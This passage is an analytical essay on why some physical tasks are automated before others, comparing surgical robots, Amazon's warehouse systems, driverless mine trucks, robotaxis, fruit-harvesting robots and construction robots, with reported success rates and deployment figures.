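For now, technology limits soft-tissue robots more than regulation does. Regulation could produce the same order of automation as variability, because regulators and hospitals are likely to be most cautious about operations on the least predictable tissue. But the experiments of Chen and colleagues involved no patients and needed no FDA clearance, and the robot's success rate still fell from 85% to 5% on unfamiliar tissue.

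Regulation and liability have a clearer effect on bone milling, where variation is low. ROBODOC first operated on a patient in 1992, but the FDA didn't clear it for hip replacements until 2008. German hospitals adopted it in the 1990s and largely abandoned it about ten years later, after patients sued over muscle damage. Yet *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery* describes ROBODOC as better than human hands at hollowing out the thigh bone. A robot can cut well and still fail commercially because of damage to the surrounding tissue, or because of who is liable when something goes wrong.

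Even Think Surgical, which makes ROBODOC's successor, TSolution One, has moved towards less autonomy. TSolution One mills the bone while the surgeon watches. The company's newer robot, TMINI, which the FDA cleared in 2023, is a handheld tool that corrects for the movements of the surgeon's hand. The bone is still as rigid and the plan still comes from a scan, so variation can't explain the change. Surgeons may want to keep control, or the handheld tool may be cheaper and quicker to set up.

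US rules also treat levels of autonomy differently. The FDA has put all the robots in Lee and colleagues' review in its moderate-risk class. Most manufacturers only had to show that their robot was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and only 39% of the robots had clinical data. Surgeons remain responsible because they approve what these robots do. Lee and colleagues note that robots at Levels 4 and 5 may need the FDA's strictest approval, which takes much more time and money.

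Variation adds to this burden. A surgeon can approve a bone-milling plan once, before the first cut, but a plan for soft tissue goes out of date during the operation. Either a person approves each new plan, which takes time, or the machine decides by itself, which makes it a higher-risk device. In the living pigs, planning and supervision took almost 19 of STAR's 62 minutes. Variation therefore indirectly causes part of the delay that seems to come from regulation.

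The harm an error could cause is, on its own, a poor predictor of which procedures are automated first. Laser eye surgery was among the first procedures that machines took over, even though a laser can permanently damage a patient's sight. Blood drawing came decades later, although mistakes there are usually minor. Greater potential harm mainly lowers the failure rate that a hospital will accept, and a milling robot can meet a strict limit because it faces few unfamiliar cases.

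Where tissue is both varied and dangerous to damage, it is hard to tell how much each property delays automation. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, predicts that breathing movements and the nearness of the great vessels will delay autonomous surgery in the chest. Breathing adds variability, while the vessels make mistakes more dangerous. The vessels also limit recovery, because a robot that tears one may not get a second attempt, whereas SRT-H needed about six corrections per operation to achieve its perfect score.

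## Warehouse robots

Warehouses are a simpler case than surgery because most mistakes do little harm and no main step takes much thought. Somebody could write complete instructions for nearly every step. Robots have carried shelves around Amazon's warehouses for more than a decade, but people still put most of the goods onto those shelves and take them off. If cognitive difficulty alone determined the order of automation, robots would have taken over every step at about the same time.

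The table follows an item from one truck to the next. The stages come from applying the five-stage ladder to late 2026.

| Step | What varies | Machine | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading a trailer | Size, weight and position of the boxes | Stretch, on sale since 2022 | Production |
| Stowing items on shelves | The item and whatever is already there | Vulcan, in trials by early 2025 | Pilot |
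| Carrying shelves to workers | Very little | Kiva's robots, which Amazon bought in 2012 | Production |
| Picking items from shelves | The item, its neighbours and its position | Vulcan, since October 2024 | Pilot |
| Packing | Number, size and shape of the items | Box-making machines that workers feed, since about 2019 | Production for some orders |
| Loading | Parcel sizes and the gaps between parcels | Cardinal, which fills carts | Pilot or early production |

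### Moving the shelves

In an ordinary warehouse, a worker walks the aisles to find each item on an order. In a Kiva Systems warehouse, squat robots drive under free-standing shelf units called pods, lift them and carry them to workers who stand at the edge of the storage area. The worker takes out the item and sends the pod away. *DoraPicker* (2016), a paper about a rival way to automate picking, credited Amazon's Kiva system with removing much of the human work of searching for items.

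The robots navigate by markers laid in a grid on the floor, and people stay off the grid. A robot therefore never has to recognise a doorway, steer around a pedestrian or adapt to a new building. The pods change places all day, but the software that moves them also tracks them, so these changes are never unexpected.

Amazon can also expand its use of these robots quickly, because it can lay the same marked grid in each new building, so the robots' environment changes little. Hercules, the successor to Kiva's robot, carries about 567 kg and reached six European sites within three months in 2017, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

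Transport robots that work around people came later. Amazon announced Proteus in 2022, and BTW Media describes it as moving wheeled carts through space it shares with people. Moving a cart requires no more reasoning or dexterity than moving a pod, so the ten-year gap is fairly good evidence that variation in the building matters, though Amazon may also have had less to gain from automating the carts.

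In October 2026 Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said the company had more than a million robots, most of them for transport. 虎嗅网 reported that it had only several thousand arms that grasp products or packages.

### Boxes and parcels

Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt, apparently faster than people do. Companies such as the clothing retailer Gap use it in their warehouses. Rivière and Denain put its price at $300,000 to $500,000, and the roboticists they interviewed said such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable. An employee still has to bring the machine to each container.

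Stretch, Boston Dynamics' robot for unloading boxes, copes with a fair amount of variation in a task that requires little precision. The containers it unloads have no markers to guide it, and the boxes differ in size and weight. But their flat sides suit a suction gripper, and a box can land several centimetres off target on a conveyor belt without harm.

Amazon's Robin arm lifts sealed packages off a crowded belt and puts them on mobile robots. Engineers first gave it rules, such as taking the largest or highest package, then trained a model on past picks to predict which grasp would succeed. In a production test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, according to 虎嗅网. Robin had by then handled more than two billion packages, so it was in routine production even though 6% to 8% of its picks failed. A failed pick often leaves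 the package on the belt for another try.

That record seems to conflict with Rivière and Denain's rating of parcel sorting, which they place two stages lower, at the lab stage. Their task also includes turning packages and flattening plastic ones so that a scanner can read the barcode. The best demonstration they found, by the humanoid maker Figure, reached 95% accuracy over an hour at about a quarter of a worker's speed.

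Failures cause more trouble when the robot handles unpacked products. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which tested a learned picking method on about 17,000 attempts, lists the possible consequences. A failed pick does little harm if the item stays undamaged in its container. An item on the floor may need a person to remove it, and two items picked together cause errors later in the process.

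### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Kiva's system left workers to recognise an item among others, work out how to hold it and get it out of a crowded bin. Amazon held a contest on this problem from 2015 to 2017. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the first round, in Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 listed items from a Kiva pod. The organisers made the task easier than warehouse work by using only 25 preselected products and only the central bins, which ordinary robot arms could reach.

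The winning robot, from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong item, or 30 correct items an hour. The 26 teams together picked 36 correct items, and about half of the teams scored nothing.

Some of the trouble came from unplanned variation. The rubber duck sometimes arrived in a plastic bag and sometimes didn't, which greatly affected the robots' vision. The crayon boxes came in two designs. Teams in the contest could choose which version to face, but a warehouse robot has to deal with both.

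Robots picked the glue bottle seven times, more than any other product. It stood upright, away from the bin's walls, and was alone in its bin in four of the five arrangements. Robots picked the boxed spark plug correctly only once. Both products were on the list, so familiarity can't explain the difference, but their size and the space around them might.

A year later, the winning robot was faster. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports a speed of about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person. Many teams did well at the new task of moving products from a container to a shelf, but the Delft team concluded from the picking results that handling diverse objects in cluttered spaces was still an open problem.

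### Stowing into fabric pods

Stowing means putting newly arrived goods into the pods. Amazon's workers do it more than 14 billion times a year, in warehouses that can each hold over a million different products. In *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), Amazon's engineers describe a robotic system that had made more than 500,000 stows in one large warehouse.

A person takes the items out of plastic containers, checks them for damage, rejects unsuitable ones such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robot cells. Each cell keeps up to 32 items waiting. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph its bins, and software estimates how much room each bin has or could have if the robot pushed its contents together. The software then matches an item to one of as many as 52 bins. This step requires the most reasoning, and the computer does it in the background.

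Several specialised machines share the physical work. One rotates the item, and another hooks aside the elastic bands across the front of the bin. The main arm holds the item between two paddles fitted with conveyor belts, pushes neighbouring items aside with a thin aluminium plank if necessary, and feeds the item into the bin.

The team classified the results of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space (about 80,000) | After pushing items aside (about 20,000) |
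|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item stays in the gripper for another try | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, below the 300 Amazon had designed the system for. People on the same floor stowed 243. People are still faster at the work inside the bin, but the robots' overall rate is close because one machine can fetch the next item while another opens the bands.

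Most of the serious failures were drops. On 4.8% of stows, the band hook missed a band or left it lying across the opening. These errors caused 19% of the drops, because the band can sling the item back out. Damage occurred on only about 0.2% of attempts, but Hudson and colleagues write that damage has to be very rare for the system to make commercial sense. Books were a particular problem, because their pages can catch on a neighbouring item and fold back.

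The bands keep items from falling out while robots carry the pods. Amazon also spreads products almost at random across the pods, partly so that two workers rarely need the same pod at once. The system therefore removed variation from the floor but added clutter and obstacles to the bins. This fits Langlois's account, in which irregularity moves to the remaining workers, better than Hanson's expectation that automating one task makes neighbouring tasks easier.

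### Vulcan's scope and calls for help

Amazon's Vulcan is a pair of robots that use touch, one to stow items and the other to pick them. Earlier robots couldn't work in fabric pods because they couldn't feel a soft barrier, and either made an emergency stop or smashed through it (Fortune, 2025). Vulcan mostly serves the top and bottom rows. Workers need a ladder to reach the highest bins, which are about 2.4 metres up.

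Amazon says its Vulcan robot can handle about 75% of the items in its warehouses at speeds comparable to those of its workers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Leonida (2025) reported in *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that the Spokane warehouse had gone from six of the robots to 30 by mid-2025. Digital Commerce 360 also reports a second site, in Hamburg, and more than 500,000 processed orders.

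According to the picking team's own paper, which 虎嗅网 summarises, the software sent the robots 6,561 requests between January and March 2025, all of which it had already judged suitable for them. The robots attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, a success rate of 90.9% per attempt but only 71.5% per request.

The robots passed about 19% of requests to people before reaching for the item, because they couldn't handle the bands or plan a safe pick. For example, the item might be hidden or have nowhere to attach the suction cup. In such cases, a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to a worker's station, which adds to the traffic on the floor. The exception rate, *e* in the cost rule, was therefore far above the 2% in the invented warehouse example.

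Rivière and Denain rate the picking of varied items as in production and describe calls for human help as rare. Such calls were not rare in the early record, although the robots have probably improved since. Dresser expects Amazon to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027. In mid-2026, Amazon forecast that its total number of robot arms would more than double that year.

Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. By February 2026, the company had stopped using it in its operations, according to a note added to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

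### Packing and loading

Packing machines don't have to find room in a partly full box because they make the box fit the order. A worker puts the items on a belt, and the machine folds and seals cardboard around them.

Finding room for an object in a container that already holds other items is still a research problem. *Pack it in* (2026) describes a robot that makes space by pushing the contents aside with the object itself. Amazon's stowing robot pushes them with a separate plank, which protects the item being stowed.

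In one factory trial, developers simplified the task of putting a bag of parts into a package to make it possible for a robot running a learned policy. According to *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), people shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the space. Both motions were hard to demonstrate by remote control, and the policy had no memory to keep track of repeated shakes, so the team changed the procedure. It also began its 2,535 recorded demonstrations with easier versions of the task, in which the bag held fewer parts or the parts had already settled.

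At the other end of the building, Amazon's Cardinal arm fills carts with packages. Like Robin, it relies on cameras and suction. Aaron Parness, who led Vulcan's development, told The Robot Report that a sense of touch could help Cardinal pack the carts more fully.

Loading seems harder than unloading, even with the same boxes. When Stretch unloads a container, the position of each box on the belt hardly matters. A robot that loads a container has to fit each box against the others, and an early mistake affects every later box.

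### Variation among items or precise contact

Carrying and picking take place in the same controlled building, so differences between buildings can't explain why the automation of picking lags that of carrying by more than a decade. A transport robot lifts one kind of pod, while a picking robot handles a vast range of products and needs much more precise contact. Either difference could explain the delay.

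Amazon's Sparrow arm handles a wide variety of products when nothing blocks the way, which is some evidence that the range of products isn't the main obstacle. Amazon introduced Sparrow in 2022, before Vulcan, and it picks up individual products by suction. According to The Robot Report, it takes items only from the top layer of a container and doesn't need a sense of touch. Sparrow now gathers leftover stock into fuller containers in a storage system that Amazon opened in Houston in 2023.

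The stowing results are consistent with this. The robots failed 9% of the time when there was free space and 33% of the time when they had to push other items aside, although the products came from the same warehouse in both cases.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contact, though, because the robot pushes only when a bin lacks free space, and those bins are fuller and less predictable. One major cause of failure was that pushing made less room than the software had predicted, for example because a heavy item wouldn't move or a hidden package jammed the others. A robot that knew exactly what was in the bin would fail less often with the same contact. Assembly-line robots that fit windshields manage precise contact in a setting where almost nothing varies.

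Perhaps robots can handle either varied products or crowded bins alone, and the combination delays them. An experiment could test this by using a single familiar product in one group of trials and thousands of products in another, with both open and crowded bins in each group.

- If variety among items is the main obstacle, success should fall with thousands of products even in open bins.
- If contact is the main obstacle, success should fall in crowded bins even when every item is the same familiar box.
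- If the combination matters most, the rate in the trials with thousands of products and crowded bins should be much lower than the other results would suggest.

Amazon probably has enough records to run a rough version of this test without new trials. It could sort past stowing attempts by how often the robots had handled the product and how many millimetres of spare room the bin had. Hudson and colleagues planned to release bin images and stowing outcomes, which would let outsiders run part of the test.

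Storage systems provide another test. If robots take over picking from open containers years before picking from banded fabric bins, in warehouses that sell the same goods, product variety can't explain the gap. That result would still support the idea that redesign matters, because the containers are themselves a redesign.

### Workers per package

The number of workers per package shipped is a better measure of automation than the total number of workers, which also grows with sales. Amazon's public statements mostly give totals. *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) compares more than a million robots with 1.5 million workers, and *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) says there may already be as many as 1.5 million robots. Neither figure shows how much work the robots have taken over, since most of them only carry things.

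Fortune reports that Tye Brady, Amazon's chief technologist for robotics, has called the idea of a battle between robots and humans in the company's warehouses a "myth". It also notes that Amazon's Vulcan robot can do much of the work in two of the most common warehouse roles. IBTimes UK's *Who Knows?* (2026) reports that a senior manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, answered "who knows?" when asked whether robots could eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own.

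In October 2025 the New York Times reported, from internal Amazon documents, that the company's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, had employed about a quarter fewer people than Amazon estimated it would have needed without automation. Amazon says the site uses eight robotic systems. The company replied that the documents were incomplete. According to GeekWire, the documents also included advice to staff to avoid words such as "automation", so Amazon's public language is a poor guide to its plans.

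The best-known outside estimate comes from the Wall Street Journal, which calculated in June 2025 that the number of packages Amazon ships itself had risen from about 175 per employee in 2015 to about 3,870. Most of that increase can't be due to robots, because other carriers made most of Amazon's deliveries in 2015. The newspaper also estimated that Amazon had about 670 employees per facility in 2024, the lowest in 16 years. That figure is easier to interpret, but it also falls when Amazon opens many small delivery stations.

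In the stowing study, one person feeds three robot cells, which together stow about 670 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person stowing by hand. That would cut the labour per item by 64%. But at the reported failure rates, the three cells would drop, damage or misplace about 38 items an hour. If each took a person two minutes to put right, the labour saving would fall to about 18%, before counting maintenance.

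## Robots on farms, mines, roads and building sites

Amazon can mark a grid on its warehouse floors, but a farmer can't stop the rain and a taxi company can't clear pedestrians off a street. If environmental variability determines the order of automation, the most tightly controlled outdoor work should be automated first and the least controlled last. Automation on mine roads and in milking stalls roughly followed this pattern. But commercial robots also survey the open seabed and carry passengers through city traffic, while people still pick nearly all strawberries and fresh-market apples.

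The table is ordered roughly from the least varied surroundings to the most. Each date is when a machine first did the work commercially without a person steering it.

| Work | What varies | First routine use | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking cows in a stall | Udder shape, the cow's movements | 1992 | Production |
| Hauling rock on private mine roads | Road surface, weather, a few known vehicles | 2008 | Production |
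| Steering a tractor across an open field | Soil, slope, weather | About 2000 | Production, usually with a person in the cab |
| Killing weeds among crop plants | Size and position of plants, light | 2010s | Production for some crops |
| Surveying the seabed | Terrain, currents, visibility | About 2000 | Production |
| Picking apples and soft fruit | Position, ripeness and visibility of each fruit, light | None | Field trials and pilots |
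| Driving passengers on public roads | People, vehicles, roadworks, weather | 2020 | Production in parts of some cities |
| Building work | Nearly everything, as the building rises | Single steps only | Mostly pilots |

### Milking stalls and open fields

Dutch farmers began using milking robots in 1992. A cow walks into a narrow stall by herself because the machine dispenses feed there. A tag identifies her, a laser or camera finds her teats, and an arm cleans them and attaches four cups. The robot has to touch an animal that can step sideways or kick, yet it reached farms 16 years before driverless trucks reached mines.

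A milking robot's stall removes most of the variation in the cow's position. The cups can attach despite small errors because their suction draws the teat in. If an attempt fails, the robot can try again or alert the farmer. Farmers have also adapted their herds by selling cows whose udders don't suit the machine, and breeding companies advertise bulls whose daughters have suitable udders. Herbert Simon's idea of adapting the environment to the machine seems to apply to livestock.

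Satellite steering reached tractors around 2000. A ground station at a known location broadcasts corrections to the satellite signal, which cuts the error in the tractor's position from metres to a few centimetres. Software then steers the tractor along parallel lines. By 2023, about 70% of large US crop farms used automatic steering, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Soil and weather vary a lot in an open field, but they hardly change where the next line should go. The driver usually stays in the cab to watch for obstacles and clear blocked machinery, so automatic steering has replaced only part of the driver's work.

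### Haul trucks on closed roads

Komatsu's driverless trucks began commercial work at a Chilean copper mine in 2008. Suppliers differ in the details, but such a system usually works as follows:

1. The mine closes off an operating area. Gates and earth banks keep out pedestrians and ordinary vehicles. Any grader, water truck or pickup that has to enter carries a satellite receiver and a radio, so the control system knows where it is.
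2. Surveyors map the lanes, junctions, loading points and dumping points, and update the map as the pit grows.
3. Dispatch software gives each truck a destination and a route. It then grants the truck one stretch of road at a time, much as railway signals do, and keeps other vehicles off that stretch.
4. The truck follows its lane by satellite positioning. Radar and laser scanners look for fallen rocks and unregistered vehicles, and the truck stops if it detects one or loses radio contact.

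Other people cause much of the variation a driver faces on a street. In a mine, gates control who enters, and dispatch software tracks nearly all other traffic. The remaining variation comes mostly from weather, dust and the condition of the road, which the mine repairs with its own graders. People still operate most of the excavators that load the trucks, a contact task in which every scoop of broken rock is different.

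Autonomous mining fleets are now large. Rivière and Denain report that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of vehicles between them. In China, the supplier CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines by July 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*). A month later, the company said it had shipped over 1,900 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Its competitor Eacon reports more than 1,500 installations on battery-electric trucks alone (Edstrom, 2026, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*). These are the companies' own totals, and a shipped truck isn't necessarily in use.

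The Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia shows why the closed area pays for itself. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks there have moved more than 500 million tonnes. If each truck needed four drivers to run around the clock, at $120,000 a year each, the drivers would cost about $37 million a year, which would pay for a lot of gates, radios and surveyors. Wages and volume therefore predict early automation here as well as low variability does.

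Not every mine has followed. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) says cost, regulation and skills gaps are slowing adoption. It doesn't list environmental variation, presumably because the companies that buy these systems know how to remove it.

### Why public roads took longer

Driverless haul trucks and robotaxis both have to track their position, follow a route and avoid collisions. Yet Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened driverless rides to the public only in 2020, 12 years after the Chilean mine began using driverless trucks, and only in a few suburbs of Phoenix. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not do.

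A robotaxi company can map its roads as a mine does, but it can't keep strangers out, fit cyclists with radios or reserve a stretch of road for one car. The car has to predict what other road users will do, and they respond to what it does. Stopping is also less safe than in a mine, because a car that stops in a busy lane may cause a crash, whereas a haul truck that stops in its lane delays some ore.

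Proving that driverless cars are safe also delays their use. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on US roads. A driverless fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the California fleet would need nearly two years. Mine trucks carry no passengers and meet only trained staff, so a mine can start using driverless trucks with far less evidence.

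Some of the delay in automation therefore comes from variation in the environment and some from the harm that errors can cause. The two are hard to separate on roads, because the same people who make a street unpredictable could be killed by a car.

### Robotaxis and driverless trucks

The best way to follow the growth of robotaxis is to watch their operational design domain, the conditions in which a company lets its cars drive. Waymo started where streets are wide and rain is rare. Its rival Cruise got a permit in San Francisco in 2022 that allowed paid driverless rides only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., on certain streets, at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. Paid driverless rides started at night there because the streets are emptier then and laser scanners don't need daylight.

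Waymo offered rides on city streets before freeways, although freeways are less variable, with no crossings, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. This order counts against the variability claim. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and it repeats the order in new cities. Its *From the road* (2026) post about Dallas says the company admitted its first riders there in February and everyone in August, with driverless freeway testing still to begin. Speed is the likely reason. A car at 65 miles an hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, and it can't safely stop in its lane when its software can't interpret a situation. Time pressure and the harm errors can cause seem to outweigh variability in this case.

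By September 2026 Waymo served 14 cities, including Denver (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In a single week in October, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Snow makes driving harder because it hides lane markings and lengthens braking distances. Denver's winters will show how much snow Waymo is willing to drive in.

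The domain can also shrink. Waymo halted its freeway service for more than two months in 2026 and resumed it at the end of July, according to Hubbard's analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Weekly rides in California dipped during the pause, then rose to about 357,000 in September. The company's reported area grew from five counties to 18, but Hubbard treats the larger area as a statement of intent because the public data don't show where the rides took place.

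Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times that quarter, about four times per 100 rides. Remote staff typically answer a question, for example about a blocked lane, while the car still does the driving. Amazon's picking robots passed about 19% of requests to people in early 2025, although a storage pod varies far less than a city. The comparison is rough because a ride contains thousands of decisions and a pick only a few, but that difference strengthens the evidence that variation alone doesn't determine how often a robot needs help.

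Requests for help can also arrive all at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Human drivers treat a dark traffic light as a minor nuisance, but many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service.

Driverless trucks are following a similar path on a smaller scale. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, at first by day and in good weather, and added night driving that summer. The company soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. Keeping to one long route lets Aurora test that stretch of road very thoroughly. Although a freeway's layout is simple, heavy trucks take longer to stop than cars, which leaves them less room for error.

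### Spraying and picking the same plants

Farms are useful for comparison because robots and people do different tasks on the same plants in the same weather. *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers* (Clarridge, 2026) reports that equipment from Bonsai Robotics can drive itself along orchard rows and spray the trees. Apple-picking machines for the same kind of orchard are still prototypes. *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* (Dorn, 2026) reports that robots at an English farm treat strawberry plants with ultraviolet light to protect them from disease, but picking robots can't match people at finding ripe fruit and harvesting it quickly without damage.

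The surroundings are identical in each pair, so variability as usually scored can't explain the gap. Contact is an obvious possible explanation. But a sprayer can also ignore most of the variation, because it treats the whole row and doesn't need to locate individual apples. A better score would count only the variation that the robot has to respond to.

Weeding helps to separate these explanations because a weeding machine has to cope with variation to find each weed among the crop plants, but it doesn't have to hold anything. Carbon Robotics sells machines that kill weeds with lasers, and Aigen is developing solar-powered weeding robots. Weeding has gone further commercially than fruit picking, which supports the contact explanation. It is still a difficult business, and Clarridge notes that Carbon Robotics recently cut jobs.

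### Harvesting robots before 2014

*Harvesting Robots for High-value Crops* (Bac, Van Henten and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 50 projects from 30 years of work on fruit-picking robots. On average, the robots found 85% of the ripe fruit and detached 75% of the fruit they found. In the 11 projects with an overall figure, they harvested 66% of all ripe fruit. They took an average of 33 seconds per fruit, ranging from 1 second for kiwifruit to 227 for tomatoes. Performance had not improved over the 30 years, apart from a possible rise in the detachment rate, and none of the 50 robots had reached the market.

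Bac and colleagues put variation first among the causes and divided it into three kinds. Fruit on one crop differ in position, size, shape and colour, and leaves hide many of them. Growing conditions differ between sites and times of day, and one orange-picking robot harvested 85% of the fruit under cloud but only 52% when the sun was low. Crops also differ, so a solution for tomatoes may not work for roses.

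The researchers didn't think precision was a serious problem. A gripper has to open wide enough for fruit of different sizes, so they considered an error of half a centimetre acceptable, and most arms were that accurate. Their second explanation was that engineers had made few attempts to simplify the task.

The economics were also discouraging. Most high-value crops cover a small area, and a pepper robot would stand idle for nearly a third of the year. One cucumber robot took 124 seconds per fruit but needed to take 10 to pay for itself.

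In his thesis on kiwifruit harvesting, Ting (2018) calculated that a robot would have to pick at least 95% of green fruit and 97% of gold fruit successfully to break even, because the fruit is valuable, apparently relative to the cost of picking it. If a fruit is worth 20 times what a person charges to pick it, a robot that ruins one in 20 loses as much money as it could save. The cost of mistakes therefore strictly limits a fruit-picking robot's error rate, even though those mistakes never injure anyone.

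### Recent field trials

Recent trials of harvesting robots cover several crops. FreshPlaza's *Robotic strawberry harvesting* summarises a farm test from 2019. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) describes a two-armed machine that picks apples by suction. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of its successor in two commercial orchards in Washington State. *CLASP* (2026) reports on a blueberry robot at a research farm. *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) covers indoor trials with real peppers hung on artificial plants.

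| Crop and setting | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries on a farm, 2019 | 53.6% | 7.5 s per pick |
| Apples, older two-armed robot | 80.7% and 79.7% in two orchards | 5.97 s per attempt, arms combined |
| Apples, newer two-armed robot | 80.0% of 1,738 attempts | 7.53 s per arm cycle |
| Blueberries on a research farm | 23 of 25 attempts (92%) | Gripper alone worked at 58% of the hand-picking rate |
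| Peppers on an indoor test row | 30 of 47 attempts (64%) | 69 s per harvest |

The newer apple robot's 80% is more fairly compared with the 2014 review's 75% for detaching fruit than with its 66%, because Zhu and colleagues counted only attempts at apples that the robot had found and could reach. The gain over the group's own single-armed robot of 2022, which succeeded 52.1% of the time, is more impressive. The count for the older two-armed robot also included apples picked on a second try, which the newer count excludes.

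Variation caused most of the failures in the orchards. Leaves hid the apples or got under the suction cup, and branches pushed the fruit aside before the arm reached it or knocked it off the cup afterwards. Precision mattered less, because the cup can attach even when it is 1.5 cm off centre. The team also put a retractable sunshade over the trees, which blocks the kind of low sun that caused problems for the orange robot.

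Most of the pepper failures had a different cause. In 13 of the 17, the cutting arm missed the stalk by a small vertical distance. If those cuts had succeeded, the success rate would have been 91%, almost the same as in simulation. The artificial plants removed much of the natural variation, but the robot still had to position its cutter precisely. Hanging the peppers on strings made this harder, so the cut might be easier on a real plant.

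The machines still damage fruit and need people. After a month in cold storage, 2.4% to 4.9% of the robot's apples had bruises and about a third had lost their stems, while 1.3% of hand-picked apples had bruises. A person drove the tractor and aligned the apple robot at every stop, and the blueberry robot's platform moved between positions by remote control. The blueberry robot made only 25 attempts, so its true success rate could be below 75%.

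Claims that robots pick as fast as people should be treated with caution. Danny Bernstein, founder of the company that will run a new test farm in Washington, told Clarridge that each arm of AgriDynamics Robotics' prototype can pick an apple in three to four seconds, nearly as fast as a skilled person. That figure comes from testing and doesn't show how much fruit the machine misses or damages. The older two-armed robot should have taken 2.25 seconds per apple under ideal conditions, but it took 5.97 seconds per attempt in orchards.

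A robot can pick more slowly than a person and still harvest as much if it works longer. *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) cites a human picking speed of as little as 1.2 seconds per strawberry, which pickers can sustain for at most four hours. A robot working 20 hours a day would pick the same 12,000 strawberries at 6 seconds each, and the tool took 5.56 seconds in an indoor demonstration. The calculation leaves out the strawberries a person picks at a slower pace during the rest of a shift. It also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only two in three do, the robot has to make an attempt every 4 seconds.

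### Replanted orchards and greenhouses

Growers can change the plants as well as the robots. In a fruiting wall, they plant apple trees close together and prune them into a flat sheet, so that more of the apples are visible and within reach. Cucumber growers can train their plants up high wires so that leaves hide fewer of the fruit. Bac and colleagues note that a cucumber robot did much better on varieties with long fruit stalks, and that Dutch breeders said they could produce pepper plants whose fruit don't grow in clusters.

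There is little evidence that simplifying the growing environment raises harvesting robots' success rates. The apple robot succeeded about 80% of the time in both a fruiting wall and an orchard of tall, narrow trees. But both are modern layouts that make fruit easier to reach, and the trial included no older, bushier trees for comparison. The 2014 review had too little data to show a reliable difference between orchards, greenhouses and open fields.

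An orchard also lasts for decades, so growers who replant only when trees wear out will be slow to switch to fruiting walls. Fruiting walls make picking easier for people too, which reduces the labour costs that a robot could save.

A greenhouse removes wind and rain, steadies the plants' growth and lets a robot run on rails between rows, but leaves still hide fruit. Its bigger advantage may be that it concentrates many plants in one place. *1,000-pound wheels and robots now farming Dyson strawberries* (Franco, 2025) describes Dyson's English glasshouse, which holds 1,225,000 strawberry plants, some on giant wheels, with robots working among them. If each plant bears 50 strawberries a year, that is about 61 million picks, so a redesign would add very little to the cost of each pick, unlike in a small strawberry field.

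### Building sites

Building sites differ in their ground, weather, design and the order in which trades arrive. Each site also changes as the work proceeds. A wall that a robot mapped on Monday may have a doorway on Tuesday and a stack of plasterboard in front of it on Wednesday.

Rivière and Denain found that construction robots mostly handle single steps, such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying. People operate many demolition machines remotely, so those machines don't count as automation here. The steps that suit robots tend to involve unusually regular surfaces. For example, wheeled robots print the positions of walls on bare concrete floors, and gantry robots tie the steel bars of bridge decks, where the same crossing repeats thousands of times.

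Builders can also move some of the work to factories, which already make roof trusses and wall panels with automatic saws and nailing machines and truck them to the site. People still fit the panels together on uneven ground, so a forecaster who counts "framing a house" as one task would have to decide whether this counts as automating it.

### Why navigation came before fine assembly

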